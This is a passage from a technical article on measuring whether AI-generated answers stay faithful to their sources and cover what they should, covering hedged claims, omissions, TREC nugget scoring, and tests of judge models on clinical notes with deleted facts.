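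The table would change if "may" were read throughout in its everyday sense of "may or may not". The report would not entail B's hedged claim, and B would not entail the report's definite one. The same holds for C's claim about the deck. B and C would then score 3/4 in both directions, like D. The everyday reading makes a changed hedge easier to notice, but it doesn't show whether the answer became more or less certain, as the strict reading does.

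### How entailment models label hedged claims

Real checkers follow neither reading consistently, partly because of how researchers define entailment. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that datasets for this task usually rest on common sense instead of strict logic. An annotator following the instructions could accept "overloading may have caused the cracks" because it is obviously true if overloading did cause them, or reject it because it sounds less sure than the report. Some strengthened claims also look acceptable because a claim only has to be very likely true. If a report says that the deck will probably need replacing, then "the deck will need replacing" is most likely true.

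An older experiment suggests why researchers could ignore hedges and still get good results. In *Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining*, Guillou, Bijl de Vroe and colleagues (2021) used news stories to learn which events entail others, for example that being elected president entails running for president. On a general test, they got better results by keeping statements about what might happen or what someone claimed had happened, and ignoring the hedges, than by removing those statements. The scores were 0.190 and 0.171, although they had expected removal to give cleaner results. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, measured only where precision is at least 50%. On a test about sports results, removing the hedged statements worked better, at 0.468 against 0.453.

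Guillou and colleagues suggest that news stories tend to mention a possibility only when it is already fairly probable. One story in their data said that Michael Dell and an investment firm would buy the computer company Dell, and another reported the next day that they had. By contrast, sports writers speculate about every match, including about the side that later loses. A checker that ignores hedges can therefore do well on a broad benchmark and still fail where the outcome is in doubt, as with the bridge deck.

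The language models of 2023 often ignored hedges too. For *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) wrote 100 pairs of sentences in which the first contained an adverb such as "allegedly" or "possibly" and the second left it out. They tried nine adverbs in each pair, for a total of 900 examples. The right label was always neutral, and human annotators chose it every time on a sample of 100. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose it only 38% of the time and called 61% of the pairs entailment. An earlier version chose neutral 70% of the time. GPT-4 did worse on some sentences that opened with phrases like "I hope" or "I suspect". For example, hoping that a princess has had a baby does not imply that anyone has given birth, but GPT-4 labelled 97% of the pairs of this type as entailment.

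A model that makes this mistake passes answer C, because the error in C is a lost hedge. These models are old, though, and the 2026 results are more mixed. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on short inferences about parties and meetings, with reasoning turned off or set low where possible. The table gives average accuracy for four of the inferences, two that soften a claim and two that strengthen one.

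| Inference | Correct answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" to "might" | Follows | 74.3% |
| "Must" to "probably" | Follows | 63.3% |
| "Might" to "probably" | Does not follow | 44.7% |
| "Probably" to "certain" | Does not follow | 68.3% |

These averages make the better models look worse than they are, because they include some very small models and some awkwardly negated questions. "Does it not follow that...?" was especially hard, with an average accuracy of 29.2% across all the inference types. A faithfulness check would normally ask a plain question, and on plain questions the models differed enormously:

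| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |

These figures cover all the inference types in the benchmark, including some that do not change a claim's certainty, so they only roughly indicate how the models would treat B and C. Qwen3 0.6B accepts almost every inference and would probably pass both. GPT-5.4-mini rejects a third of the valid inferences, so it might flag B, but the benchmark would count that as an error. Gemma 4 31B comes closest to the ideal logician, so it should catch C but pass B, because better logic helps a model detect strengthened claims but not softened ones.

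Some apparent logical errors are reasonable readings. Ozeki and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". They counted the inference as valid because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. GPT-4o answered that it did not follow because "can choose to" makes the matter sound optional, and most people would probably agree. A judge model that reads sentences this way might reject "A may have caused B" for sounding less certain than "A caused B", which is what a user worried about B would want. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues argue against training models to follow formal logic strictly if they are meant to spot misleading claims.

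### Checks that allow these changes on purpose

Some judges let omissions and altered hedges through because they are instructed to. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that work through a checklist of yes-or-no questions and pass an answer only if every reply is yes. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write ten checks for answers from the RAGTruth dataset. In the prompt, they told it that "leaving information out is fine" and that the judge should consider only what the response says. None of the ten checks covers missing information, so the judge had no reason to fail an answer like A.

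The lists differed in how they handled hedges. Under one RAGTruth check, the judge had to fail a response that presented uncertain statements as definite, which covers C but not B. A similar list for SummEdits, a dataset of conversation summaries, required the summary to keep the certainty of what people said and added "and vice versa", which covers both. Opus wrote the two lists from nearly the same instructions, so whether a judge looked for softened claims may have been due to chance.

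Asgari and colleagues then showed Opus 48 RAGTruth responses with human labels and asked it to revise the checks to match. The new list includes the sentence "Moderately strengthening or softening the source's hedging while keeping its direction is acceptable." According to Opus's explanation, the old list had failed responses for slips such as a hedge made slightly firmer, while the human annotators failed only material errors. On a separate set of responses, the share of faithful ones that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of faulty ones that the judge caught fell only slightly, from 91.1% to 89.3%.

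This was a clear improvement according to those labels. But RAGTruth has no separate label for changed certainty, so the labels don't measure how many altered hedges passed under the new list. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence about hedging, because Opus rewrote all ten checks at once. A judge using the new list could easily pass B but might still fail C, because the same check requires it to reject claims that something will definitely happen when the source reports no such event.

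When Opus reviewed the revised list without seeing any labels, it reversed the tolerance by adding checks that a response keeps the source's level of certainty and has no misleading omissions. After these and other changes, the share of faithful responses that passed fell to 46.4%. Stricter wording on hedges and omissions may be right for a particular use, but someone has to decide that and supply labelled examples that reflect the decision.

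The study's main experiment shows that a judge model can miss omissions unless it is asked to check for them. The judge compared security reports on invented computer networks with a full list of each network's settings. When the instructions asked only whether a report was correct, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that missed a planted weakness, and Opus 5.5 passed three quarters of them. When Sonnet was given six hand-written checks per network, including checks for the planted weaknesses, it caught every report that missed one.

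Those checks worked only for omissions their author had foreseen. When Asgari and colleagues added another weakness to each network without telling the author, the hand-written checks caught none of the reports that left it out. Opus had revised another list after seeing reports already marked pass or fail. That list included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all twelve. Opus later deleted the question from nearly every list, in one case calling it vague. The judge then caught only 25% of these unforeseen omissions in one run and 8% in another.

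### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

An omission is arguably not a faithfulness error, since every summary leaves things out and a metric that penalised this would favour copying the source in full. That is a good reason to report coverage separately from the support rate. It also means that a support rate of 100% does not show that an answer is safe to act on.

Whether an omission is an error depends on the task. In the security experiment, a report failed if it missed a real weakness, because readers needed to know about every one. Missing information was acceptable under the prompt for the RAGTruth checks, which makes sense for a short news summary. The bridge example is closer to the security case. The official asks what follows from the inspection, and A includes only the possibility that the deck needs replacing. A reader could reasonably assume that nothing else follows. This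 is also an implicature, because people expect an answer to include the most important thing its author knows.

The defence is weaker for softened claims. A length limit can explain why a writer left out the truck closure, but not why they added "may" to the cause of the cracks. The task does affect how precise a claim needs to be. Hasan and colleagues point out that "might have known" and "probably knew" carry different weight as legal evidence, while someone catching up on a casual chat may not care about the difference. A developer can choose to ignore such small changes, but a high support rate does not show that the changes are small.

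## Coverage and the choice of what an answer should include

Coverage registers the missing claims that the support rate ignores, and a formula makes it easier to see how importance can enter the score. Suppose that n source claims belong in the answer, and let c be 1 for each claim the answer states and 0 for each claim it leaves out. Then:

- Coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ n

Under this formula every missing claim costs the same, whether it is the truck closure or the colour of the railings. A weighted version gives each claim an importance w:

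- Weighted coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A system could raise its coverage by adding claims indiscriminately, true or not, so researchers usually combine coverage with the support rate by taking the harmonic mean of the two:

- Combined score = 2 × support rate × coverage ÷ (support rate + coverage)

The harmonic mean of support and coverage is usually called the F1 score. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An answer that states only the claim about the deck has full support but 25% coverage, so its F1 score is 40%, while the ordinary average would be 63%.

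The combined score also has limitations. It gives answers A, B and C the same 0.86, although A and B fall short on coverage and C falls short on support. It would also give full marks to an answer that copied the whole report, so an evaluation that uses it needs a length limit.

Weights matter when two answers omit different things. Answer A omits the truck closure. A shorter answer, E, includes the closure but omits the cause of the cracks and the state of the deck: "Inspectors found cracks in two of the eight beams. The bridge is closed to trucks until repairs are done." Both answers have a support rate of 100%.

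| Answer | Report claims it states | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, claim 4 weighted 3 | Combined score, equal weights | Combined score, claim 4 weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| E | 1, 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

E scores higher than A when the closure has more than twice the weight of each other claim. The haulage manager would probably weight it that heavily, but the budget officer would not, because he or she needs to know about the deck.

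### Whole source, retrieved passages or question

Choosing the denominator, the list of claims that belong in the answer, is harder than choosing the weights. In the bridge example, all four claims belong. But suppose the inspection file has forty pages, the search returns two of them, and the official asks only about the beams. Coverage could then mean how much the answer includes of the whole file, of the two pages, or of what the official needs to know about the beams.

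People rarely want an answer to cover the whole source, and an experiment with embeddings suggests how a metric that rewards full coverage would behave. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so a program can measure how similar two texts are. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, trained a small embedding model to rate a rewording with the same facts as closer to the original than a near-copy with one fact changed. The rewordings were supposed to keep every fact, so the model learned to treat a missing fact as a difference.

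Adeola then tested it on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with expert ratings. With the training, the correlation between article-summary similarity and the experts' ratings for factual consistency fell from 0.206 to 0.020, and the correlation with their ratings for relevance fell from 0.412 to 0.120. The experts gave full marks for consistency to one summary, about Chelsea and the footballer Yoshinori Muto, but its similarity score dropped from 0.91 to 0.45. The summary was accurate but left out some of the article's details.

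Omission may not explain the entire fall. The training also compressed most similarity scores into a narrow, high range, and the model began giving overly high scores to texts that mention the same names. But in the Muto example, at least, a good summary seems to have scored low because of the missing details.

Measuring coverage against the retrieved passages separates the writing model's omissions from the search system's. But it also counts irrelevant material, since retrieved passages usually contain plenty that the question doesn't call for.

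The best-known evaluations measure answers against what the question needs. They are part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The list of expected facts comes from relevant documents anywhere in the collection, including ones a given system never retrieved. An answer may therefore lack a fact because the system's search didn't find it. One TREC task reduces this problem by giving every participant the same 100 passages.

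Some scores also require a citation. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes one tool that credits a fact only if the answer cites a document containing it, and another that credits the fact with or without such a citation. An answer that states the truck closure but cites the wrong page would lose credit under the stricter rule, although it omits nothing.

The right denominator for finding omissions as defined here is narrower than any of these. It includes only the claims that are needed to answer the question and that also appear in the text the model received.

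### Where the list can come from

Someone or something still has to write that list. There are five main options, each with a different cost:

| Source of the list | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A complete structured record | Rules that turn data into facts | Few subjects have such a record |
| Key facts written by people | Hours of work for each question | People disagree about what is essential |
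| A reference answer | Someone who has already done the task | Does not exist for a new request |
| Facts extracted by a model | Some model calls | Can list too much, and systems can predict it |
| Importance learned from past summaries | Thousands of documents with summaries | Repeats past writers' habits |

A reference answer is the simplest of these. If a person has already written a good answer, its claims become the denominator. But Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that in live use the reference is the document the model has been asked to produce. It also reflects one writer's choices. If the writer forgot the truck closure, an answer can omit it and still get full coverage, and including it doesn't raise the score.

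### Formula 1 races and weather forecasts

Santillana's study of June 2026 comes closest to a complete list of what an answer should include. It applied rules to public timing data from 157 Formula 1 races to produce 7,253 instances, each with data, a prompt in English, Spanish or Portuguese, and the facts a good explanation should contain. Of the instances, 3,159 concern undercuts and overcuts, in which a driver tries to gain a place by stopping for new tyres earlier or later than a rival. Another 2,444 concern defending track position, 1,500 concern tyre strategy, and 150 are race summaries.

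The scorer recognizes eight types of claim: the lap of a pit stop, a change of tyre compound, the number of stops, the compound used in a stint, the finishing position, whether a move was an undercut or an overcut, its outcome, and the time gained. An answer about one driver's tyre strategy should include the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the compound changes, and the finishing position.

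The scorer misses any omission or invention outside the eight types. In one case, the data mentioned a protected teammate without giving a name. A model named the teammate as Verstappen and described an effect on the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the model still got a perfect support rate. Santillana therefore describes the list as complete only relative to the facts the rules can derive.

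The scores also depend on the program that extracts claims from each explanation. Santillana used a language model from the GPT-5 series for all three languages and checked its results against two alternatives. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, from a different developer, produced the same ranking of systems, and the scores for individual explanations correlated at 0.82 with the original ones. A simple pattern-matching program for English agreed less well, with correlations of 0.80 for the ranking of systems and 0.50 for individual explanations. Santillana leaves a comparison with human judges to later work.

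Six general-purpose models explained a sample of 207 instances:

| Model | Support rate, Portuguese | Coverage, Portuguese | Combined, Portuguese | Combined, Spanish | Combined, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.776 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.555 |
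| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.588 | 0.598 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.794 | 0.858 |

Santillana's main example is Grok 4.3 in Portuguese, which had the highest support rate, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the facts and came last on the combined score. Grok led GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 on support and trailed Gemini by only 0.009 on the combined score, so a slightly different sample could have changed either result. In English, Grok had the best combined score of the six models, but that result also calls for some caution because a platform's content filter blocked 71 of the English inputs for Grok and DeepSeek, about a third of the sample.

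Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a better example of the same effect. In both Spanish and Portuguese, it had the lowest support rate of the six models, but it covered over 80% of the facts and had the highest combined score, with a lead of 0.18 in Portuguese.

To get more complete answers, Santillana prompted five of the models in English to state every fact the data supported, but average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Only Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini improved, by about 0.1 each. Most of the fall came from Grok, which went from 0.84 to 0.27. Without Grok, the average would have fallen only from 0.55 to 0.52.

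The model left out much more when told to leave out nothing, an odd result that may come from how coverage was measured. Santillana warns that failed claim extractions can silently count as zero coverage, an error that reversed one ranking until rescoring corrected it. The experiment shows that asking for completeness doesn't reliably produce it, but is weak evidence that such requests reduce coverage.

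The weather part of the study used 150 public forecast records per language, each with a temperature, wind, chance of rain and state of the sky. Here too, the models ranked differently by support rate than by combined score. In English, DeepSeek had the lowest support rate of the five models, 0.864, but the highest coverage, 0.850, while the other four each covered about half of the facts. Santillana considers the effect milder than in racing because a weather record has few facts to omit.

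Training on the list can nearly eliminate the gap. Santillana trained small models on template explanations, and they reached combined scores of about 0.98, well above any of the general-purpose models. But the templates state the same facts that the scorer checks for, so the models had in effect been trained on the answers. Santillana acknowledges that questions outside the templates would be the real test.

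### Nuggets chosen by people

For questions answered from prose, TREC has used human judgement since 2003. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos et al., 2025) describes the method and a recent attempt to automate it. An assessor reads the relevant documents and writes a list of nuggets. A nugget is a fact that the assessor can judge to be either present in an answer or absent from it. The assessor marks each nugget "vital" if a good answer must have it, or "okay" if it is worthwhile but not essential, and then checks each answer against the list.

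For the question of how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, one nugget rated "vital" was that they sold slaves to European traders. A nugget rated only "okay" was that their actions had a lasting negative effect on Africa. Writing a list of nuggets from scratch took about two and a half hours per question, compared with about an hour for editing a language model's draft.

The main score in the 2024 evaluation was the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. This is weighted coverage with a weight of 1 for vital nuggets and 0 for the rest. If the first and fourth claims of the bridge report were vital, answer A would score 1/2 and answer E 2/2.

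An answer that supports only part of a nugget gets no credit for it. Answer B's "may have caused" could therefore score no better than omitting the cause, but only if whoever does the matching treats the hedge as partial support. The prompt for automatic matching distinguishes between passages that capture the nugget fully, partly or not at all, but it has no rule about certainty, so a high nugget score does not guarantee that an answer keeps the source's level of confidence.

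*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 evaluation, which used longer questions with several parts. One was about how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and also about equipment, training and mindset. A language model split each question into parts, and people reviewed the result. A part counted as covered if the answer fully supported at least one nugget belonging to it.

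When people did the matching, the best system covered 70% of the parts but only 39% of the vital nuggets, the information assessors considered essential. Similarly, an answer to the bridge question that mentioned the cracks and the five-year estimate would cover "what the inspection found" without saying what caused the damage.

### Nuggets written by a model

Human lists are expensive, so researchers have let language models write them. In the system Pradeep and colleagues built, GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets. It then labels each one vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. GPT-4o's lists had about 18 nuggets, compared with about 14 in the assessors' lists, and GPT-4o labeled a larger share of its nuggets vital.

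The difference can be far greater. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes another part of TREC 2025, in which systems wrote reports from news stories in four languages. In a trial run, language models turned passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146 nugget questions per report. In the main test, the assessors wrote the questions themselves and produced 16. If those 16 questions were among the 146, a report that answered only them would score 100% on the short list and 11% on the long one.

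A model that writes lists therefore has to select facts as well as extract them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, compared three ways to choose 20 nuggets from the same pool of candidates. They measured how closely the resulting ranking of systems matched a ranking from human-written nuggets using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Choosing the facts that came up most often scored 0.54, worse than the 0.59 from choosing at random. A classifier trained on human-written nuggets, with 19 criteria such as relevance and fit with the reader's goal, scored 0.73. Frequency seems to be a poor guide to importance. For example, an inspection file might mention cracks on every page but an important fact, such as the truck closure, only once.

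Li and colleagues also write each nugget as a question with a set of acceptable answers. Both 305 feet and 93 metres can then be correct answers to "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?", whereas a list of statements might count them as two separate facts. A nugget can require all of its answers or any one of them.

Another weakness of model-written lists is that the system under test may be able to guess them. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) argues that a competent RAG system can reproduce or approximate nuggets that came from a language model. Li and colleagues saw signs of this in ten of the systems they scored, which used a report writer that plans its text around nuggets and runs on the language model Llama. Those ten got inflated scores when Llama also wrote the nuggets for the evaluation, but not when Claude did. They expect that the inflation would return if the report writer also ran on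 Claude.

### How well automatic scores match human ones

The table shows how closely system rankings based on automatic nugget scores agree with rankings in which people did the matching. The last column converts τ into the approximate share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

| Evaluation | Automatic steps | Human comparison | τ | Pairs in same order |
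|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG 2024 | List and matching | List edited from a model's draft | 0.887 | 94% |
| RAG 2024 | List and matching | List written by people | 0.727 | 86% |
| NeuCLIR 2024 | List and matching | List written by people | 0.586 | 79% |
| NeuCLIR 2024 | Matching only | List written by people | 0.630 | 82% |
| RAGTIME 2025 | List and matching | List written by people | 0.505 | 75% |
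| RAGTIME 2025 | Matching only | List written by people | 0.578 | 79% |

The RAG figures come from Pradeep and colleagues. The others come from Li and colleagues' May 2026 paper, which has the most recent results. NeuCLIR, like RAGTIME, asked for reports based on news in several languages. Lawrie and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.549, for matching alone on RAGTIME.

The 0.887 agreement is probably inflated. The assessors started from a model's draft, which may have anchored their choices, and they agreed less when they wrote the list themselves. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller number of questions, 20 instead of 36.

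Weak systems can also inflate these figures, because any reasonable method will put them at the bottom. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Clarke and Dietz in which τ was 0.89 for 75 systems but only 0.51 for the best 20. Developers usually want to choose between good systems, so the lower figure is more relevant. Li and colleagues' own method showed no such drop, with a τ of 0.75 for a subset of 12 systems given top priority by their developers and 0.73 for all 59. But that test used the same automatic matching on both sides, so it doesn't measure matching errors.

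Agreement is lower on single questions. In the 2024 RAG evaluation, the average τ per question was between 0.36 and 0.54 when both steps were automatic. When people edited the list and the model did only the matching, τ on the main score rose from 0.49 to 0.66. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) also supports having people decide what matters and a model do the repetitive checking. On these figures, that is the better option if the list has to be right for each question, although 0.66 is still too low to trust the verdict on any one answer.

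The scores are even less reliable than the rankings. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, marking 27% of the edited nuggets as fully supported where the assessors marked 36% of the same nuggets. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient. All twenty systems for which Upadhyay and colleagues report both scores scored higher with automatic matching than with human matching, and the system that the assessors scored highest rose from 0.39 to 0.48.

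The gap was wider in RAGTIME. For the system with the best combined score, the assessors measured coverage of 0.227, while the automatic scorer, which ran on Llama, measured 0.498. Some of the difference is due to citations, because a nugget counted only if the cited document supported the sentence, and the assessors were stricter about that. A figure such as "50% coverage" is hard to interpret without knowing which model did the matching and how people would have scored the same answers.

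### Learning what matters from past summaries

None of these lists exists when a hospital system summarizes a new patient's notes. Lin and colleagues avoid needing one by splitting omission detection into salience (whether a sentence in the notes belongs in the summary) and coverage (whether the summary contains it). Only coverage depends on the new summary, so a model can learn salience in advance from clinicians' past summaries.

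The training data came from 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's summary and found that the summaries reflected about 36% of them, at least indirectly. A smaller model then learned to predict from the notes alone which sentences a summary would reflect. For a new admission, it ranks every sentence by salience and passes the top 100 to a judge model. Any of these that the judge can't find in the new summary becomes a candidate omission.

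Lin and colleagues tested this on summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 25 admissions. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a version in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence instead. The clinicians did not know which method had produced which candidates.

| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rates importance |
|---|---|---|
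| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Top candidate confirmed by at least one | 48% | 52% |

OmitEHR was no better at picking the single most important omission, but it did better further down the list. It cost 3 to 13 cents per summary, depending on the judge model, about a sixth as much as having the same model rate every sentence.

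It is less clear that the learned model is better at recognizing salience in general. On GPT-5-mini's labels, it scored 0.828, compared with 0.806 for GPT-5-mini's own importance ratings, but it had been trained on labels of that kind. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, the learned model scored 0.820 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.857, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians' review of actual omissions is therefore stronger evidence for the method, even though it covered only 25 admissions.

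Deciding what matters was also the main source of error. At least one clinician rejected 179 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, 146 because the information wasn't important enough and 66 because the summary already contained it (some were rejected for both reasons). The two clinicians disagreed on 28% of the candidates.

The review measured how many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many real omissions OmitEHR missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission to find them. Some of the misses are probably systematic. If clinicians have habitually left a certain kind of fact out of their summaries, the model will have learned to treat such facts as unimportant and won't flag their absence from a new summary.

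## Whether a judge model can detect missing content

The nugget scorers and OmitEHR give a judge model the facts to look for. A simpler method would be to give the judge the source and the answer and ask whether anything is missing. This would avoid the work of writing a list of facts, but the judge would have to identify the missing ones itself.

### Finding deleted lines

The easiest version of this task is to compare a complete text with a copy that has lines missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* with poems, number sequences, and GitHub code changes. They deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers, showed a model both the original and the shortened copy, and asked it to list what was missing. The input averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a short program could have done the task perfectly.

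The best of the 14 models, Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning switched on, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 penalizes a model for copying the entire original. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

Fu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse with three of the models, adding lines instead of deleting them. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick |
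|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, lines deleted | 73.5% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Poems, lines added | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Code, lines deleted | 35.7% | 31.3% | 29.0% |
| Code, lines added | 97.1% | 92.1% | 86.2% |

On average, scores were 56.9 points lower for deletions than for additions. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the added lines were about Harry Potter and the prompt said so. A model could pick them out by subject without comparing the two copies.

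The proposed cause is attention, which lets each token in these transformer models draw on information from other tokens. A deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to, unlike an added one. To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because showing the model where to look would help whatever the cause.

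Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for anyone checking grounded answers, because an answer like A in the bridge example lacks only one claim.

Newer models do much better on parts of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which introduces a standard format for describing machine learning tests, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored almost 99% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code it scored only 23% with one prompt and 45% with another because it listed many lines that weren't missing. It found 93% of the deleted lines with the first prompt and nearly all of them with the second, but it listed an average of 26 and 13 lines, respectively, when fewer than four were missing.

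In the first run, the model failed to follow instructions on long prompts, so the researchers split the material into chunks, added automatic checks, and reran the chunks that went wrong. With the better prompt, the F1 score across all the material rose from 71% to 96%. The rerun therefore shows what a newer model can do with these changes, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

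Fu and colleagues warned that a model that solves their test may still be unable to handle subtler omissions. A grounded answer rewrites its source and properly leaves most of it out, so a judge can't find an omission by comparing the two line by line.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to an item, without an original for comparison. The researchers had either added a wrong entry to each key or removed correct ones. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at catching wrong entries than missing ones. When two entries were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, although they suggested about one addition per key even when the key was complete.

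A stronger model, GPT-5.1, seemed far more balanced, with a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. But it also raised false alarms, proposing changes to keys that had no errors. Its detection rate was clearly higher than its false-alarm rate for wrong entries, but not for missing ones. A judge that often flags missing content will sometimes be right by chance, so a detection rate for omissions means little without the false-alarm rate.

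### Building notes with known omissions

The most thorough test of judge models on omissions comes from medicine. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, so the transcript is the source and the note is the answer. Three published audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether a judge model that reads the transcript and the note can find the omissions.

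The test required pairs of notes that were identical except that one included a particular fact and the other definitely lacked it. Clinicians' notes were unsuitable without editing. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of them, from two public collections, against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. More than half of all the discrepancies were missing facts, and the test would have counted a judge's correct report of one of these as a false alarm.

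They therefore built their own pairs of notes:

1. A language model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a good note should include, with a supporting quotation for each. Three further model checks looked for unsupported facts, trivia, and anything that could not have come from the transcript.
2. A model repaired the clinician's note to match the list, which produced the clean note.
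3. A model found every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact, and a model from another developer checked the result.
4. A program deleted the fact, either everywhere or only in its main location, with small repairs to grammar where necessary.
5. Models from two developers checked that the right text had gone, that no other fact had gone with it, and that the note still read naturally. Pairs that failed were discarded.

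The first step, listing the facts, seems reliable. For consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote themselves, the model's lists contained 646 of the 650 facts on the human-written lists. The repairs were less complete, and 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

Removing a fact entirely was harder than expected. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the final checks, often because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note looked cut. About a third of the facts originally appeared in more than one place.

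Fox and colleagues used 495 of the finished set's 500 pairs for evaluation. The fact is entirely missing in 150 of these, part of it remains in 86, and a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note in 57. The other 202 pairs have added or altered content instead of an omission. The pairs use 112 clean notes, several of which appear in more than one pair.

Each fact also has a severity grade. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, supporting if getting it wrong would only make the note a weaker record, and peripheral otherwise. Two language models barely agreed on these grades without written instructions (kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two models given a rubric reached 0.66.

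Fox and colleagues made 185 of the omission pairs by following these steps. They took the other omission pairs, and all 202 pairs with added or altered content, from an earlier version of the test set. This difference in origin could have distorted the comparison between the two kinds of error, but when they used only the newer omission pairs, the best judge's gap between the two kinds widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329.

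### Comparing two notes and flagging one

A judge can be scored in two ways, and the results can look very different. Paired discrimination measures how often the judge gives the faulty note a lower score than its clean twin, with ties counting half:

- Paired discrimination = share of pairs in the right order + ½ × share of ties

One judge ordered 27% of omission pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 63%. With each tie counted as half correct, its result was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The ties show that the judge usually detected no difference between the two texts.

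A hospital using a scribe, however, has only one note and no clean version to compare it with. The judge either flags the note or passes it, so the relevant measures are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues call a judge usable if it flags notes with omissions clearly more often than clean ones and flags no more than 10% of clean notes.

### Eight judge designs

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and it ran either once or eight times with the results combined. All eight designs used the same GPT model, with reasoning switched off and short answers, to reflect what companies can afford to run on every note.

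| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
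| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
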